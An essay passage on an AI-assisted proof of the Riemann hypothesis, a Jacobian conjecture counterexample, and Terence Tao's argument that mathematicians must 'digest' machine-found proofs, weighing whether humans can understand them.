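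2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make these sums swing up and down too far. The line is at one half, so suppose there were a zero at 0.6. The swings would then grow roughly like x^0.6, while the ceiling can be as low as x^0.55. When x is 10^20, that is a trillion against a hundred billion. Far enough out, an upward swing would break the ceiling, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

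A reader can follow the second and third stages with no idea why the ceiling holds. The map places the difficulty in the first stage, so Buzzard's remark applies mainly to that stage.

Maier reports that even the first stage descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis, about points on curves. To show that there aren't many points, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at every point, there can be at most 100 points. Vanishing repeatedly means that the polynomial's derivatives are zero there too, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of getting the same effect from a very long chain of "theta lifts", an existing technique for turning one highly symmetrical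 function into another.

From this description, the central idea looks like a new combination of concepts mathematicians already had, much like AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. But the people describing it don't yet claim to have mastered the proof, so they could have missed something less familiar in the details.

Mathematicians clearly don't lack interest in the proof. Hundreds crowded into a lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the Cambridge mathematician Jack Thorne talk about it, as the magazine Plus reported in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to a wider version of the hypothesis that covers whole families of number systems, though its result depends on three published theorems that it hasn't checked in Lean. Using a method in a new case is normally a sign of understanding, but people and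 machines worked on this extension together, so the result alone doesn't show how much the people understood.

People could read a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, but it didn't establish the theorem. Masullo had written its 940 pages by hand over many years and released them on the day of Alpöge's announcement. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated the argument into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

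### Length and difficulty

Length is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. A week before Alpöge's announcement, a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to a Lean project that had checked the Riemann hypothesis for all zeros up to a height of 100 million. That proof took 240 million lines, about 14 times as many as Alpöge's, but it is much easier to understand. Nobody had doubted the result, and the method is clear because it confirms a finite number of zeros.

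Short results can be hard to understand as well. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length. If a map never squashes any small region flat, it is reversible close up, so that nearby points always go to different places. The conjecture said that such a map must also be reversible as a whole. It is still open for lists of two numbers, but in July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample for three numbers, x, y and z, that Claude Fable had helped to find:

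- first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can confirm by hand that the map isn't reversible, because the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The third output for the second point, for example, is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A slightly longer calculation shows that the map is reversible near each point. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day, gives a computer-checked version.

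None of this explains why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculated that about 1,299 unwanted terms had to cancel, while a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The cancellation looked miraculous, and he thought a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map.

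Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, which Tao set out in simpler terms the day after the announcement. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs give the same product and the cubic alone doesn't determine the pair. But if the cubic changes only slightly, its roots move only slightly, and it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor. The multiplication can therefore be reversed near a given pair, but not across all pairs at once. Tao then had to restrict it to a three-dimensional set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary space. This works for one of three possible types of restriction, which he could verify by calculation but had no fully satisfying explanation for.

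Tao's account clearly shows the difference between checking and understanding. The formulas look arbitrary, but someone who knows about the three roots can see why three points should coincide. The account also shows that people can understand most of a result and still have one step they can only check.

### Tao on digesting proofs

Three months before the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain. He argued that mathematicians should put less value on generating proofs, and especially on being first, and more on "digesting" them.

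He divides the work on a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb it into their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks in its most natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He thinks the last stage is the most valuable, and that AI tools will help with it least. As long as proofs were scarce, mathematicians could concentrate on finding them, because whoever solved a hard problem usually developed ideas that helped with the other stages, but AI can now complete one stage without advancing the others.

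Tao doesn't think better AI writing will solve everything. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so the reader knows where to slow down. A very polished text can make a routine step and a brilliant one look equally easy. Tao says that as a young man he came to understand Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

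Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert talk about it. By this standard, the Riemann proof was correct but incomplete when it appeared. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something people can share that gives them insight, so the Lean files don't count as one. This disagreement is mostly about the word "proof", since mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true and can safely use it, whatever they call the files. Tao's version keeps the useful point that a correct proof can leave most of the work undone.

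Tao also expects proofs to arrive faster than people can digest them. Some proofs were already waiting to be understood before November. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which would let mathematicians label its points consistently with triples of complex numbers. They had been looking for such a structure since 1947. A researcher at OpenAI then proved a version of the result formally, but in *Transformation* Kakaes quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid as saying that the effort to digest Alpöge's proof had "just begun".

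People could fall permanently behind in a queue like this even if they could understand any proof they chose to study. If AI produced ten major proofs a year and specialists could digest only one, 90 would be left after ten years. AI can help clear the queue by rewriting proofs and drafting explanations, as it did in November, but people would still have to learn the proofs themselves.

### Does the shrinking proof show a lasting gap?

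The rewrite shows that at least 99 per cent of the original code was unnecessary. The proof was therefore unreadable mostly because of how Claude and Alpöge had first written it, and a few days of work fixed this. AI proofs are often simplified after they first appear. For example, Fortnow reported that researchers had posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the first.

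But the shrinking is only indirect evidence about human understanding. Claude did much of the rewriting, so it shows that the proof had a much shorter form, not that people could grasp it. Even the shortest proof may be very long. The proof of the four-colour theorem still needed a computer after its list of cases fell by about two thirds in some twenty years.

It would be just as premature to conclude that people can't understand the proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. It was much shorter and entirely human, yet several teams of experts took until 2006 to publish full accounts of it. By 5 December 2026 Alpöge's proof had been available for only 15 days and the short version for ten, so mathematicians would not have understood it yet even if it contained nothing beyond them.

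These weeks show that people can be certain of a major theorem before anyone can explain it. People can't yet understand the Riemann proof *in practice*, but it provides no evidence that they can't understand it *in principle*. The map gives some reason to think they will, since the ideas it describes come from existing mathematics.

Specialists could test their progress by changing the problem. Someone who understands the arithmetic stage should be able to say, without running code, what would happen to the ceiling if the chain of theta lifts were half as long. If number theorists still can't answer questions like that after several years with the short version and good AI teachers, the case for a lasting gap will be much stronger.
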